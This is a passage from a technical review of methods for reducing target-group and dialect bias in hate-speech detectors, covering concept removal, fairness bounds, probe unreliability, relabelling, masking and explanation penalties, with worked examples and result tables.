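The choice of encoder mattered about as much as some of these components. Replacing BERT with RoBERTa raised F1 from 0.66 to 0.79 on MHS. On Jigsaw, it raised HF from 0.0042 to 0.0071, a worse score than FEAG's with BERT.

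### Leakage, and who identifies the targets

Chen and colleagues did not train a new probe on the filtered representations, so we don't know whether GetFair removes target information, even for the groups it was trained on. For Muslims or white people in Jigsaw 1, even the discriminator's accuracy couldn't help answer this, because the discriminator has no output for those groups. More even error rates are useful whatever their cause, but they don't show that removing target information caused them. The hypernetwork is given the group, so it could in principle even out the errors by shifting the scores of posts about one group up or down.

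GetFair needs labels for the groups a post mentions before it can select a filter. In the experiments, human annotators provided these labels for both the training and test posts. A platform would need software to produce them. Chen and colleagues suggest word lists or a trained detector, but do not address the task themselves because they consider it well studied. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict the targeted groups on the MHS corpus, and describe the problem as less studied than hate-speech detection.

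If such a detector fails to recognise that a post about a mosque concerns Muslims, GetFair applies no filter or the wrong one. The detector may also fail more often for some groups than for others, a problem that *Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion* addresses. New groups are the hardest case, because the detector has to notice that a post is about a group it wasn't trained on. The equations also define no filter for a post without a target, although most posts on a platform mention no group.

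### Subtracting the bias from the score

A much simpler correction is possible if the target group is already known. In *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024) took 333 sentence templates from HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate-speech detectors, and filled each with the names of seven groups in turn. They subtracted the template's median score from each sentence's score, then averaged these differences for each group to get the detector's bias towards it. To debias a new post, they subtract the bias towards its target group from its score. If the bias towards Muslims is 0.13, a post about Muslims that scores 0.65 drops to 0.52.

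They tested this on more natural sentences generated by a language model. With Perspective's "identity attack" score, the share of hateful sentences caught rose from 62% to 78% for women and from 55% to 75% for disabled people. It fell from 97% to 84% for Black people and from 95% to 86% for gay people, whose scores had been too high. Precision for gay people rose from 0.90 to 0.99, which means the share of flagged sentences about them that were harmless fell from 10% to 1%. Average F1 rose from 0.84 to 0.88.

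The correction barely helped detectors whose scores are nearly always close to 0 or 1, including one based on a large language model. It needs no training or access to the representation, and where it works, it could handle a new group as soon as someone added the group's name to the templates. Chen and colleagues did not compare GetFair with a correction of this kind, and Jin and colleagues, who cite GetFair, did not test it.

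### Keeping the target in a separate part

CADET, a later method introduced in *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (Zhao, Patwa and colleagues, 2025), stores the target separately instead of filtering it out. It divides a post's representation into four parts: the writer's motivation, the target, the style and the context (such as the platform). It uses only the motivation part to decide whether the post is hateful. CADET doesn't need a filter for each group, and target labels are optional.

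CADET uses adversaries to keep information about the context out of the other parts. It separates motivation from target with a penalty that pushes the two vectors towards a right angle, which is a weak guarantee of separation. Suppose the motivation part is (1, 0) for posts about Muslims and (−1, 0) for posts about Christians, while the target part is (0, 1) and (0, −1) respectively. The two parts are always at right angles, yet each reveals the group perfectly.

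Zhao and colleagues mainly aim to detect implicit hate after training on explicit hate, and vice versa. CADET reached an average macro-F1 of 0.81 on this task, a relative improvement of 13% over the best earlier method. This result measures detection across explicit and implicit styles and doesn't establish that error rates are similar across target groups.

### HateDebias: one bias after another

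GetFair is supposed to handle a new group without retraining. *HateDebias* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies the alternative, in which developers keep training the model as they discover new biases. Its benchmark contains 23,276 English tweets and four attributes of the people who wrote them: age, gender, ethnicity and country. Face-analysis software estimated the first three from profile pictures, which adds errors. Because the attributes describe the writers rather than the people the tweets are about, *HateDebias* measures author bias, and only its set-up carries over to target groups.

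Lin and colleagues divided the tweets into four equal parts and assigned one attribute to each. The model trains on the parts in turn, debiasing for one attribute at a time, and they ran this in all 24 possible orders. Their own framework adds two safeguards against forgetting. It penalises changes to the representations learned at the previous stage, and it retrains on the 5% to 10% of earlier tweets that were hardest for the model.

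The table shows accuracy and the equality difference for false positives, averaged over the four attributes. Both are in percentage points.

| Training | Accuracy | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| All attributes at once, no debiasing | 85.9 | 5.58 |
| All attributes at once, adversary | 85.5 | 5.95 |
| One after another, no debiasing | 86.7 | 6.17 |
| One after another, adversary | 88.1 | 6.84 |
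| Lin and colleagues' framework, adversary | 83.9 | 4.88 |
| Lin and colleagues' framework, contrastive learning | 83.9 | 4.36 |

An adversary on its own made the differences larger, whether the model trained on all attributes at once or one after another. The framework reduced them, but its accuracy was two to three points lower than with no debiasing. Within the framework, contrastive learning, which changes which posts have similar representations, worked better than an adversary. The benchmark doesn't include false negative rates by group, so the framework may have reduced one kind of unfairness while increasing another.

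The tweets in the benchmark do not change over time, although Lin and colleagues present it as close to real conditions. By design, its four parts have the same mix of labels and authors and differ only in the attribute for which the model is being debiased. Forgetting was also less of a problem than the set-up suggests. For all five methods in the relevant comparison, the false positive differences for earlier attributes were on average no larger at the end of training than right after the model had been debiased for them.

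### Newer tests with new targets

Holding out a group, as Chen and colleagues did, changes both the target and the wording, because posts about Muslims are worded differently from posts about Christians. *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (2025) tests the two changes separately. One of its tests combines unfamiliar targets with threats and insults from an existing collection, and another combines familiar targets with new threats and insults. A filter that hides the target should help mostly with the unfamiliar targets.

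Others try to obtain posts about the missing groups. Casula and Tonelli, in *On the Impact of Hate Speech Synthetic Data on Model Fairness*, start from 1,000 MHS posts and add about 30,000 synthetic ones to reduce the imbalance between targets. *PersonaHate* (2026) has language models write in the voice of invented personas, and fine-tunes detectors on posts about six topics that arose after most datasets were collected, including anti-Asian hate during the pandemic and the war in Ukraine. Without such training, Qwen3-32B, an open language model, reached an F1 of 68.3% on these topics, with a gap of 37.6 points between topics, and several commercial services missed much of the hate. This approach requires new training for each new target, which GetFair was meant to avoid, but nobody has to identify the target of every incoming post.

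## What removal must cost in accuracy, and how it can fail

Most of the methods described so far lowered accuracy, some by less than a point and others by many points. Part of this loss is unavoidable if a method removes all target-group information and the groups have different base rates. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a minimum for the errors in that case. Other losses come from the way a method finds what to remove, and a better method could avoid them.

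### The errors must add up to the base-rate gap

If a representation holds no information about the target, the classifier flags the same share of posts about every group. Take one group with base rate p. Let q be the share of its posts that the classifier flags, m the share that are toxic but missed, and f the share that are harmless but flagged. The flagged posts are the toxic ones, minus those missed, plus the false alarms:

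q = p − m + f

The group's error rate e is m + f, which can't be smaller than the difference between m and f. That difference is also the distance between q and p:

e = m + f ≥ |f − m| = |q − p|

For two groups with base rates p₀ and p₁ and the same flagged share q, this gives

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |q − p₀| + |q − p₁| ≥ |p₀ − p₁|

The last step holds because the distance from p₀ to p₁ by way of q is never shorter than the direct distance.

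Suppose 30% of posts about gay people are toxic and 10% of posts about Christians are. If the representations contain no information about the target group, a classifier's error rates for the two groups must add up to at least 20 percentage points, so at least one group has an error rate of 10% or more. The table shows the best possible results for such a classifier on 100 posts about each group.

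| Share flagged in both groups | Toxic posts about gay people missed | Harmless posts about Christians flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 of 30 | 0 of 90 |
| 20% | 10 of 30 | 10 of 90 |
| 30% | 0 of 30 | 20 of 90 |

Each row has 20 errors. Flagging less than 10% or more than 30% of posts produces more errors, and a classifier that flags nothing makes 40. In the middle row both groups have an error rate of 10%, but the errors on posts about gay people are all missed hate, while those on posts about Christians are all false alarms.

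The derivation assumes nothing about encoders, so the bound also applies to methods that mask words or adjust thresholds, if they make the flagged shares equal.

Real base rates lead to a similar result. In Civil Comments, Duchêne and colleagues count 12,062 comments that mention gay and lesbian people, 28.28% of them toxic, and 58,584 that mention women, 13.66% of them toxic. If a classifier flags the same share of each group's comments, its error rates on the two groups must therefore add up to at least 14.6 percentage points. An otherwise perfect classifier could equalise the shares by missing about 1,760 of the 3,410 toxic comments about gay and lesbian people, or by flagging about 8,570 harmless comments about women. The first option produces far fewer errors, only 2.5% of all these comments if we ignore any overlap. Training for overall accuracy would therefore favour it, and about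 half the toxic comments about gay and lesbian people would go unflagged. Zhao and Gordon note that overall error can stay small even when the error on a minority group is large.

### Partial removal can be free

Hardly any method removes the target completely. For partial removal, Zhao and Gordon prove a weaker bound:

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |p₀ − p₁| − d

Here d is the total variation distance between the two groups' representations, which is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. The best possible probe for leakage has a balanced accuracy of (1 + d) / 2, so a probe that reaches 60% shows that d is at least 0.2. With base rates of 30% and 10%, the bound is then zero or less, so it does not imply any errors. The modules from Linz left 66% to 75% leakage for dialect, which helps explain how they could lower accuracy by less than a point.

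The bound may also be lower than the errors a classifier makes anyway. Zhao and Gordon tested adversarial training on US census data, predicting whether a person earned at least $50,000 while hiding the person's gender. The base rates were 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women, a gap of 19.7 points.

| Weight of the adversary | Sum of the two error rates | Gap in share predicted to be high earners |
|---|---|---|
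| No adversary | 27.5 | 18.9 |
| 1 | 28.6 | 11.3 |
| 5 | 29.5 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 36.0 | 2.8 |

Getting most of the way to equal shares lowered accuracy by two points. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 lowered it by another 6.5 and narrowed the gap by only 0.4. Zhao and Gordon take these results as support for their theory, and the direction does fit. But the errors already exceeded 19.7 points without an adversary, so the bound can't explain why they rose. A strong adversary apparently also destroyed information unrelated to the trade-off.

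They also prove a more favorable result, that hiding the group makes the two groups' error rates similar if the same labeling rule suits both groups and the labels contain little noise. But when the groups' base rates differ, these conditions can't all hold once the representations match, because the same representations must then correspond to a different share of toxic posts in each group.

### Independence among posts with the same label

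The bound comes from forcing the flagged shares to be equal. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) drops that requirement. It aims to give toxic posts about the two groups the same distribution of representations, and to do the same for harmless posts. Any classifier that uses such representations satisfies equalised odds, because its flagging rate for toxic posts is the same for both groups, as is its rate for harmless posts.

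A perfect detector now passes the test, and so does one that catches 90% of toxic posts and flags 5% of harmless ones in both groups. With the base rates above, the second detector would flag 30.5% of posts about gay people and 13.5% of posts about Christians, a difference of 17 points. Under equalised odds, this difference can never exceed the gap between the two groups' shares of posts labelled toxic, which is 20 points here.

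Zhao and colleagues train such a representation with two adversaries, one for each label. For hate speech, one would see only toxic examples and the other only harmless ones. They also replace the usual loss with one based on the balanced error rate, the false positive rate plus the false negative rate, so that the rarer label counts as much as the common one. They tested the method on two datasets. On the balanced one, it lost less accuracy than earlier methods. On the imbalanced one, only their method made the groups' error rates equal, but it was less accurate. Rare groups would be a problem in hate-speech detection because an adversary would have few examples to learn from. Civil Comments, for example, has about 580 toxic comments that mention transgender people.

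Testing for leakage has to change too, because a probe can do better than chance using only whether a post is toxic. This may have happened in the Linz experiments on dialect. With the base rates above, such a probe reaches a balanced accuracy of 60%. A fair test would measure the probe's accuracy separately on toxic and harmless posts.

For moderation, equalised odds seems a better goal than demographic parity, because unequal error rates do harm, while unequal shares of flagged posts may just reflect how much of the content about each group is hateful. Removing target-group information from all posts at once aims at demographic parity. However, the case for equalised odds depends on the labels being reliable, while demographic parity doesn't use labels.

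### When the base rates are themselves biased

Base rates vary a lot with how researchers collect posts. *ModelCitizens* (2025) takes its posts from Toxigen, a collection of machine-generated statements about minority groups, and adds invented conversations around many of them. In this dataset, 38.5% of posts about women and 33.9% of posts about LGBTQ+ people are toxic, which reverses the order in Civil Comments. The bound for this pair is 4.6 points, compared with 14.6 in Civil Comments, and we can't infer the gap on a real platform from either figure.

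*Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (2021), which also analyses Civil Comments, points out that a toxic comment with an identity label need not be toxic towards that group. For example, a comment about same-sex marriage that calls a politician an idiot raises the base rate of toxicity among comments labelled as mentioning gay people.

Skewed labels can make a correct detector look inaccurate. If 10% of posts about each of two groups are hateful, but annotators also mark 20 harmless posts in every 100 about the first group as toxic, the measured base rates are 30% and 10%. A perfect detector flags 10% of posts about each group, so it appears to make 20 errors per 100 posts about the first group, exactly the minimum under the bound. A detector that copies the annotators scores 100% but wrongly flags those 20 posts, so the perfect detector's entire measured loss of accuracy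 comes from correcting the annotators' mistakes.

Skewed sampling changes how much each kind of error counts toward accuracy. Suppose debiasing lowers the share of toxic posts caught from 90% to 70% and the share of harmless posts flagged from 15% to 8%. On a test set where 30% of posts are toxic, accuracy falls from 86.5% to 85.4%. On a platform where 5% are toxic, it rises from 85.3% to 90.9%.

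Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, asked whether applying a fairness rule during training can undo biases in the data. Their examples are loans and college admissions, where good applicants from a disadvantaged group are missing from the data or wrongly marked as bad. For hate speech, the equivalent is harmless posts about a group that are missing or wrongly marked as toxic.

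An ordinary classifier can go badly wrong when trained on such data. Suppose that of 90 similar posts about a group, 60 are harmless and 30 are toxic, so the best single label for them is "harmless". If two thirds of the harmless posts are missing from the dataset, it contains 20 harmless and 30 toxic posts, and the classifier makes fewer errors on them by flagging them all.

Blum and Stangl prove that requiring equal opportunity, which for hate speech means equal false positive rates across groups, can recover from biased data the classifier that is best on unbiased data. This works because the harmless posts that remain in the data with correct labels are a random sample of all harmless posts. The best classifier has the same false positive rate on that sample, so it still satisfies the rule. A classifier that flags every post about the disadvantaged group would also have to flag every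 harmless post about the other group, where the labels are reliable and the mistakes would greatly increase its measured error.

The other two fairness rules, equalised odds and demographic parity, work in fewer cases. Wrong labels add harmless posts to those marked toxic, so the best classifier seems to miss more hate for one group and violates equalised odds. It violates demographic parity when posts are missing, because the share of posts it flags changes.

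The proof makes the strong assumptions that the groups have equal true base rates and equal noise, that the bias affects posts at random, and that data is unlimited. Sharma (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, extends the result to any data distribution and any type of classifier, if the best classifier is fair and robust and the bias meets certain conditions. Random bias is doubtful for hate speech, because annotators who misread African American English misread particular words and phrases. Equal true base rates are also doubtful, because people do use "gay" as an insult. Some of the measured loss is therefore probably real, but standard test sets cannot show how much.

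### Why a probe can point in the wrong direction

INLP and adversarial training both use a second classifier to locate the concept they try to remove. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that this classifier will usually pick up other features too. If posts about Muslims are more often hostile than posts about Christians, hostility helps to predict the group, so removing the features that predict the group also removes some of the information about hostility.

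Their theory also shows that this can happen even when the other features don't improve the probe's accuracy. In this example, the first number represents the group and the second represents hostility.

| Post | Before | After one projection |
|---|---|---|
| Muslims, hostile | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Muslims, harmless | (3, −1) | (2, −2) |
| Christians, hostile | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) |
| Christians, harmless | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |

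A probe can identify the group every time from the sign of the first number alone. But standard training tends towards the boundary with the widest margin, where the margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest post. A boundary that uses only the first number has a margin of 1, while one that uses the sum of the two numbers has a margin of 1.41, so the probe gives hostility as much weight as the group.

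INLP then removes the direction (1, 1). Before the projection, a detector that flagged posts with a positive second number classified all four posts correctly without using the group. Afterwards, it can't classify two of them. The new second number is half the difference between the old second and first numbers, so the previously fair detector now depends on the group. Kumar and colleagues prove that further projections can't undo this damage and that enough of them can destroy all the information the task needs.

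They prove a similar result for adversarial training, assuming a linear layer trained on top of a fixed representation. Under their conditions, some versions of this layer keep part of the concept, yet give the adversary the same accuracy as a version that keeps none of it and separate the task labels by a wider margin. Training may therefore lead to a layer that keeps part of the concept, and the adversary's accuracy would not reveal it.

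### Starting from a classifier that is already clean

It is normally hard to know whether a method removed the right features. Kumar and colleagues therefore tested INLP on classifiers that did not use the concept to be removed. One classifier, based on RoBERTa, judged whether one sentence contradicts another. The concept was the presence of words such as "nobody" and "never", which are more common in contradictions. They trained this classifier only on sentences without such words, so it could not learn the association, and a good removal method should have left it unchanged.

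They repeated this with two sets of tweets. In one, the classifier predicted whether a tweet mentions another user, and the concept was the author's gender. In the other, it predicted sentiment, and the concept was race. In a fourth, artificial dataset, the task was to detect number words and the concept was sentence length. For each dataset they varied κ, the share of examples in which the task label and the concept label agree. A κ of 0.5 means no correlation, and 1 means the two labels always match.

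INLP lowered the contradiction classifier's accuracy to that of guessing at every κ tested above 0.5. Accuracy fell below 60% on the tweets and to 50% on the artificial data, where the number words alone were enough for perfect accuracy. It fell faster when the correlation was stronger, and retraining the last layer after each projection did not prevent the drop.

Stopping the removal early to protect accuracy can leave a classifier that depends on the concept more than it did at the start. On the artificial data with κ = 0.8, accuracy began to drop after about seven projections. By that point, changing only a sentence's length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 points.

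For adversarial training, Kumar and colleagues looked at examples that break the usual pattern, such as contradictions without a negation word. They compared a classifier's accuracy on these with that of a clean one:

spuriousness = |1 − accuracy / clean accuracy|

A classifier that gets 60% of these examples right when a clean one gets 80% has a score of 0.25. Adversarial training lowered the score on the contradiction task but left it well above zero. It brought no significant improvement on the other three datasets, and on the artificial one the score was zero after ordinary training but not after adversarial training. No setting of the adversary's strength from 0.00001 to 2 removed the problem. Adversarial training also made an initially clean classifier use the concept.

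Probes also seemed to detect concepts that the representations didn't contain. On representations from clean classifiers, a new probe was right about half the time at κ = 0.5, as expected, but its accuracy rose with κ because it used task features. So leakage of the kind Elazar and Goldberg measured doesn't always mean that removal failed.

None of the four tasks is hate-speech detection, where the correlations may be milder. For example, if a dataset has equal numbers of posts about two groups, and 30% of the posts about one group and 10% of those about the other are toxic, κ is 0.6. Still, the losses that Park and Cho found when they applied INLP to abusive tweets match this theory's predictions. The results at κ = 0.5 also suggest training each probe only on posts that share the same label, a remedy Ravfogel and colleagues had already used. Toxicity can't help predict the group when all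 the posts are toxic.

### Replies since 2022

Kumar and colleagues expected every method based on a probe to fail in similar ways. LEACE uses group averages instead of a probe. In the four-post example the averages are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so LEACE would change only the first number, and the detector's verdicts would stay the same. But if one group had more hostile posts than the other, the averages would also differ in hostility, and LEACE would remove some of the information about hostility.

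Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2023), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, try to separate concept features from task features before removing any. Their method, JSE, trains a concept classifier and a task classifier together and keeps their directions at right angles. It removes a direction only if statistical tests show that it predicts the concept better than chance and better than it predicts the task.

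Holstege and colleagues repeated the test with a contradiction classifier trained on clean data, using two exclamation marks at the end of a sentence as the concept. Only JSE left accuracy intact, while INLP, R-LACE, LEACE and an adversary all lowered it more as the correlation grew. But when they trained BERT on data that contained the correlation, JSE did no better than LEACE and R-LACE. They suspect that fine-tuning had made the concept and task features overlap. This second test is closer to hate-speech detection, where models normally learn from correlated data.

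A later method adds a second condition to LEACE. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, look for a projection P that satisfies

P Σ(x, z) = 0

P Σ(x, y) = Σ(x, y)

Σ(x, z) lists how strongly each number in the representation varies with the concept z, and Σ(x, y) does the same for the task label y. The first condition prevents linear probes from detecting the concept, and the second leaves the representation's linear relation to the label unchanged. The method, called SPLICE, uses the projection that meets both conditions and changes the vectors least.

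Holstege and colleagues tested SPLICE on toxicity classification, but the concept they removed was a comment's language (English, German or French), not its target. They trained on data with increasingly strong links between toxicity and language, then tested on data without this link. As the link grew stronger, SPLICE increasingly outperformed LEACE, both in overall accuracy and on the combination of label and language with the lowest accuracy.

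The same paper proves that SPLICE has no advantage over LEACE if developers retrain a linear last layer without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), because every projection that removes the same directions then leads to identical predictions. SPLICE can improve on LEACE only if the last layer stays fixed or is retrained with such a penalty, as it was in the toxicity test. Like LEACE, SPLICE faces a conflict between equal averages and equal error rates.

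The decoder that Simai and colleagues use also guards against losing too much information, since a large reconstruction error is a sign that the method has removed more than the group information. A probe for the group can't detect this loss, because it does equally badly on a vector that has lost only the group information and on one that contains no information at all.

Kumar and colleagues recommend checking that any removal method does not make a clean classifier start relying on the concept, and that the final classifier has a low spuriousness score. They also point to alternatives that don't require finding the concept in the representation. Developers can train on pairs of texts that differ only in the concept, or impose fairness directly on the classifier's predictions. They consider the latter a better-defined task, and more relevant when the aim is fair decisions.

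## Relabelling, masking and other methods that leave the representation alone

Developers can also try to reduce identity-term bias by changing the training posts, the labels, the loss or the final score, without erasing anything from the post representation. Few experiments compare these methods directly with removal. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tested several of them on the Founta tweets but left out adversarial training, because Xia and colleagues had made only small gains when they used it to try to hide dialect in the same tweets.

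### Debiased training and data filtering

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on about 86,000 tweets, 32,000 of them labelled toxic. They made separate lists of neutral identity terms such as "gay" and "Muslim", slurs (including reclaimed ones), and swear words that refer to no group, then measured how often the model flagged harmless tweets containing words from each list.

LMixin trains a simple model and RoBERTa together. The simple model receives only the number of listed words in a tweet, while RoBERTa receives the whole tweet, and the loss depends on their combined prediction. If the simple model gives a toxic tweet a high score because of a swear word, the loss is small, so training barely pushes RoBERTa to respond to that word. Developers discard the simple model after training.

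The other methods keep only a third of the training tweets. AFLite discards tweets that simple linear classifiers label correctly, on the theory that spurious correlations make them easy. DataMaps tracks a model's confidence in each tweet's label during training and sorts the tweets into easy (high confidence), hard (low confidence) and ambiguous (changing confidence).

| Training | Accuracy | Harmless tweets with identity terms flagged | Harmless tweets with swear words flagged |
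|---|---|---|---|
| All tweets, no debiasing | 94.2 | 10.2 | 64.7 |
| LMixin, swear words | 89.7 | 14.0 | 43.7 |
| LMixin, all three lists | 90.4 | 11.2 | 44.6 |
| Random third | 94.1 | 9.3 | 67.2 |
| AFLite | 93.9 | 11.3 | 68.0 |
| DataMaps, ambiguous | 94.3 | 7.4 | 64.4 |
| DataMaps, hard | 94.5 | 6.3 | 62.0 |
| DataMaps, easy | 94.0 | 5.9 | 60.3 |

LMixin removed about a third of the false alarms over swear words, but it nearly doubled the overall error rate and did not help with identity terms. Zhou and colleagues did not train a version for identity terms alone, because a simple model that used only those terms was 63% accurate, no better than labelling every tweet harmless.

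DataMaps did better on identity terms. The published rates fit a test set with 293 harmless tweets containing such terms, so training on the hard third of the data cut the number flagged from about 30 to 18. Training on the easy third cut it slightly further, even though identity terms correlate more strongly with toxicity there (0.08) than in the full data (0.04). Zhou and colleagues conclude that weakening an association in the data does not necessarily produce a less biased model. Identity terms hardly predict toxicity in these tweets to begin with, compared with a correlation of 0.67 for swear words, so the dataset is a poor test of the bias that Jigsaw had found in its own model.

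### Relabelling tweets in African American English

Zhou and colleagues noticed many wrong labels in the test tweets, so they tried correcting labels instead of debiasing the model. They gave GPT-3 four example translations and had it rewrite the toxic-labelled AAE tweets in white-aligned English. If a classifier judged the translation harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to non-toxic. In a complaint about bad texters, for instance, GPT-3 replaced "bruh" with "bro" and dropped a mild swear word, and the tweet's label changed to non-toxic.

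Relabelling changed 954 of 8,260 labels. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and on average agreed with 84% of them, so perhaps 150 of the new labels are wrong.

| Training | Harmless AAE tweets flagged | Tweets by white authors flagged | Tweets by Black authors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tweets, no debiasing | 16.8% | 7.2% | 12.6% |
| LMixin, dialect | 16.1% | 7.5% | 12.6% |
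| AFLite | 16.8% | 7.3% | 11.6% |
| DataMaps, hard | 13.7% | 6.4% | 11.7% |
| Relabelled tweets | 12.7% | 6.9% | 10.6% |

The last two columns come from 12,000 other tweets, whose authors had stated their race in a survey. Nobody had labelled these tweets for toxicity, so the comparison assumes that Black and white authors write toxic tweets equally often.

Relabelling produced the lowest rate for AAE tweets and the smallest gap between authors, and F1 fell by only 0.7 points. That drop may not be real, because the test labels contain the same errors. Zhou and colleagues conclude that correcting the labels works better than debiasing a model trained on biased ones.

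The relabelling result only weakly supports Zhou and colleagues. DataMaps came within one point of it on African American English (AAE) tweets with a third of the training data. Every correction changed an AAE tweet's label from toxic to non-toxic, which would teach a model to flag fewer AAE tweets even if the tweets were chosen at random. The published results include no control with 954 random label changes, so they don't show how much the GPT-3 translations contributed. Zhou and colleagues advise against using the method in practice, partly because GPT-3 had probably seen little AAE.

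The case for relabelling is also much weaker for identity terms. A tweet and its translation into another dialect should get the same label, but swapping a minority group for a majority group can change what a sentence means, so Zhou and colleagues did not extend their rule to identity terms. Jigsaw's labels had also passed an audit, which suggests there would be less to correct.

Correcting dialect labels evidently doesn't remove target bias. Jin and colleagues tested five detectors on sentences that differed only in the group they named, and the model Zhou and colleagues released had the largest bias. On a scale from 0 to 1, its scores for sentences about Black people averaged 0.34 above the median for the same template. On more natural sentences, it caught 96% of the hate against Black people but only 25% of that against women. Jin and colleagues did not test the same model without relabelling,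 so the bias may come entirely from the original tweets.

### Masking identity terms

Masking hides selected words before the encoder processes the post. *Stereotypical Bias Removal for Hate Speech Detection Task using Knowledge-based Generalizations* (Badjatiya, Gupta and Varma, 2019) describes an early version that replaces these words with something more general, such as a part of speech or a broader category. One way they found the words was to give the classifier each word on its own. If "muslims" alone scores 0.81, for example, the word needs replacing. This can reveal associations that nobody would put on a list. One classifier scored "kat is a woman" at 0.63 and "alice is a woman" at 0.23. Bias fell as the replacements became more general, and Badjatiya et al. report no significant loss in detection.

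Ramponi and Tonelli (2022), in *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, mask only the words that correlate with hate in a dataset without really indicating it. They report that masking is a strong baseline for fairness, but that robustness is hard to achieve. Which words are masked seems to matter a good deal, since Schäfer and colleagues' crude automatic list clearly hurt detection.

Masking can fail even with a sensible list of terms, because some attacks can't be recognised without knowing which group they target. In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) removed 25 group terms from posts on Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech. BERT then flagged far fewer harmless news articles, but the share of hateful posts it caught fell from 67% to 60%.

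### Penalising the importance of identity terms

Kennedy and colleagues proposed leaving the terms in the post and penalising the classifier for relying on them. They measure the importance φ of a word w by how much the score drops when they mask it:

φ(w) = average of [s(x) − s(x without w)]

loss = hate-speech loss + α · Σ φ(w)²

Here s is the raw score for "hate" minus the raw score for "not hate", and α sets the penalty's strength. The average runs over versions of the post in which a language model has replaced the words near w, so φ reflects what the word contributes regardless of the words around it. If "black" raises the score by 1.5 on average, the penalty with α = 0.1 is 0.1 × 1.5² ≈ 0.23. The classifier can still learn that the word matters in a particular combination, because most of the replacement contexts don't contain that combination.

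Kennedy and colleagues measured false positives on New York Times articles that contain the group terms, assuming that none were hateful apart from quotations. They trained each version ten times. All figures are percentages.

| Method | F1, Gab | Recall, Gab | News articles flagged after Gab training | F1, Stormfront | News articles flagged after Stormfront training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 67.9 | 66.8 | 22.2 | 55.4 | 7.7 |
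| Terms removed | 63.4 | 60.1 | 10.2 | 54.6 | 7.5 |
| Penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 69.0 | 16.8 | 55.6 | 6.1 |
| Penalty, α = 1 | 66.7 | 69.4 | 9.9 | 55.0 | 4.6 |

On Gab, the penalty with α = 1 reduced false alarms as much as deleting identity terms did, without the loss of recall. This is good evidence for keeping them visible. The gain was smaller on posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, but the untreated classifier had flagged fewer news articles there. News prose is quite unlike social media posts, so the benefit for harmless posts could be larger or smaller.

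The penalty makes the classifier rely more on other words, which are not necessarily better evidence of hate speech. In Kennedy and colleagues' ranking of words by importance, "muslim" fell 1,855 places and "poisoned" rose 357, as intended, but "stayed" also rose 5,606 places.

### Using explanations to find and reduce bias

Wang and colleagues examined this approach more broadly. They compared 16 variants of explanation methods, which score how much each word contributed to a model's prediction. They used two encoders, BERT and RoBERTa, and three generative language models, Llama3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B.

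They first tested whether explanations reveal biased verdicts. For each comment, they compared the importance that the explanation gave to the identity term with the change in score after swapping the group. For the best explanation methods, the two were generally highly correlated. For Qwen3-4B, they split 4,000 verdicts on comments about race in half by the importance of the identity term. Swapping the group changed the score by an average of 5.0 percentage points in the upper half and 0.1 in the lower half. When Qwen3-4B judged the same verdicts for bias, it flagged only 86 as biased, and these were less biased on average than the rest.

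One of the best methods for BERT was occlusion, which removes a word and measures the change in score. This is similar to measuring the change after swapping the word, so the correlation isn't very surprising. If a developer can swap the group automatically, measuring the bias directly is simpler. Direct measurement also worked better for choosing the fairest of several models, where explanations were unreliable.

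Wang and colleagues then trained models with a penalty like Kennedy and colleagues' and compared them with six other debiasing methods. The table shows how the other methods affected the gap in false negative rates between groups, in percentage points, for BERT on Civil Comments. Religion covers three groups instead of two, so its figures are sums over more gaps.

| Method | Race | Gender | Religion |
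|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 10.0 | 12.0 | 30.9 |
| Balanced groups | 10.5 | 5.4 | 30.3 |
| Balanced groups and labels | 10.6 | 7.3 | 33.1 |
| Comments with swapped identity terms | 18.5 | 7.6 | 24.1 |
| Dropout | 10.8 | 3.5 | 27.2 |
| Attention entropy | 11.7 | 7.1 | 26.5 |
| Causal debiasing | 8.0 | 10.7 | 30.5 |

Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, and attention entropy discourages the model from concentrating on a few words. All six methods narrowed the gap for gender, but only causal debiasing narrowed it for race. Wang and colleagues report that explanation penalties substantially reduced the gap for race, gender and religion, usually with little loss of accuracy. The penalties almost always matched or beat the other methods on a combined score for accuracy and fairness.

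However, they chose the penalty strength separately for each fairness measure. The model with the smallest gap in false negatives may therefore not be the one whose scores change least after a swap, and a developer has to deploy a single model. The comparison also includes no adversary or projection, so we can't tell from it whether penalties work better than removal.

A penalty on explanations could make a model look fair while it remains biased. Wang and colleagues tested this for racial bias. Attention-based explanations became much worse at detecting bias, especially in models trained with an attention penalty, while occlusion remained effective. An audit should therefore use a different kind of explanation from the one used in training.

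### Judging each word in context

*Reducing Target Group Bias in Hate Speech Detectors* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2021) focuses more on groups for which a detector is inaccurate. The paper's BERT model was 81% accurate on posts about Black people but 41% accurate on posts about Black women, and there were far fewer training posts about them.

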